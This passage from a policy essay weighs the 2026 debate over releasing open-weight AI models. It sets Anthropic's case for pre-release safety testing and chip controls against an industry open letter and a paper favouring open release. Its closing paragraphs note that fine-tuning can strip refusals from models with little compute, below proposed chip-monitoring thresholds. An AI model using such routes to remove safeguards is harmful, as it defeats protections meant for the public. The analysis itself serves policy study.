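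A narrower agreement on safety tests before release could be easier to reach. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic calls for such tests for every sufficiently capable model and accepts that they would have to include China to be effective. It thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons made with AI, because that is in China's own interest. Countries could agree on these tests without inspecting each other's chips, although a government could avoid them by keeping a model secret.

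Tensions between the US and China in mid-2026 made even that harder. AsiaOne reported that the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese open-model developers, which it accuses of stealing American technology.

### The dispute over open weights

Companies that favour open weights make their case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It had 25 signatories that day (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Microsoft gives a final total of more than 270. The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed later, but not Anthropic.

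Both sides accept that developers lose control of model weights once they release them, but they dispute whether the benefits of release outweigh this. The signatories also concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for caution because developers can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse after a release, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

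The signatories argue that a ban would be the wrong response. Open models let organisations control their own data, avoid dependence on one supplier and pay less for routine tasks. The signatories also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in. The signatories add that closed models can be stolen and can fail in ways that outsiders can't see.

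Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and regards those without dangerous abilities as a public good. It also thinks that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would not stop the people it worries about, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It worries more about an authoritarian government training a powerful model in secret and giving it only to its army and security services. That scenario involves neither open weights nor required safeguards, because the government would hold the model itself. To prevent it, Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on large-scale distillation.

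Anthropic and the signatories disagree about who gains more from wide access. Anthropic doubts that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as its example. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence took years for COVID-19 even with an emergency vaccine programme. The letter's example is from cybersecurity, where a fix can spread much faster. Each side may be right about its own example, but neither gives measurements. Anthropic would settle the question by testing each model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and expects that research may eventually make open models safer.

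There are commercial interests on both sides of the dispute, but they don't settle it. Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Companies that sell closed models gain from rules that burden open ones. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips or cloud services, so they gain when customers run models themselves.

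*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects to restrictions on different grounds, arguing that they may move the risk somewhere less visible. People who can't get open models legally will use informal channels, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit them. The paper's evidence comes mostly from controls on chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Weights are much easier to copy than chips, so smuggling them would probably be easier, but the evidence doesn't show how many people would bother when legal hosted models are available.

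Much of the burden of restrictions would fall on poorer countries. The paper cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of these offer GPUs. A government without such hardware can't train its own model, but can download a small one and adapt it to local languages and needs on ordinary servers. *MAIAM* aims to preserve this option by restricting only the most capable models, which would leave these countries dependent on foreign services for the strongest ones.

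*The Open-Weight Paradox* also argues that banning open releases would not address the underlying weakness, because customers can strip refusals from closed models through fine-tuning services too. This overstates the similarity, because the operator of a fine-tuning service can stop the job or delete the resulting model, while the developer of a published model can't.

The paper proposes letting weights circulate and putting the controls into chips. Chips would sign a record of every training run above a set amount of compute, tie the most capable models to approved copies, and report regularly to an authority, which could restrict any chip that failed to report. The paper acknowledges that chips sold before these rules would stay outside them for years. A larger gap is the compute threshold, which the paper specifies only as well below the level of leading models. Removing refusals takes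 so little compute that it would go unrecorded unless the threshold were low enough to cover ordinary small jobs as well.
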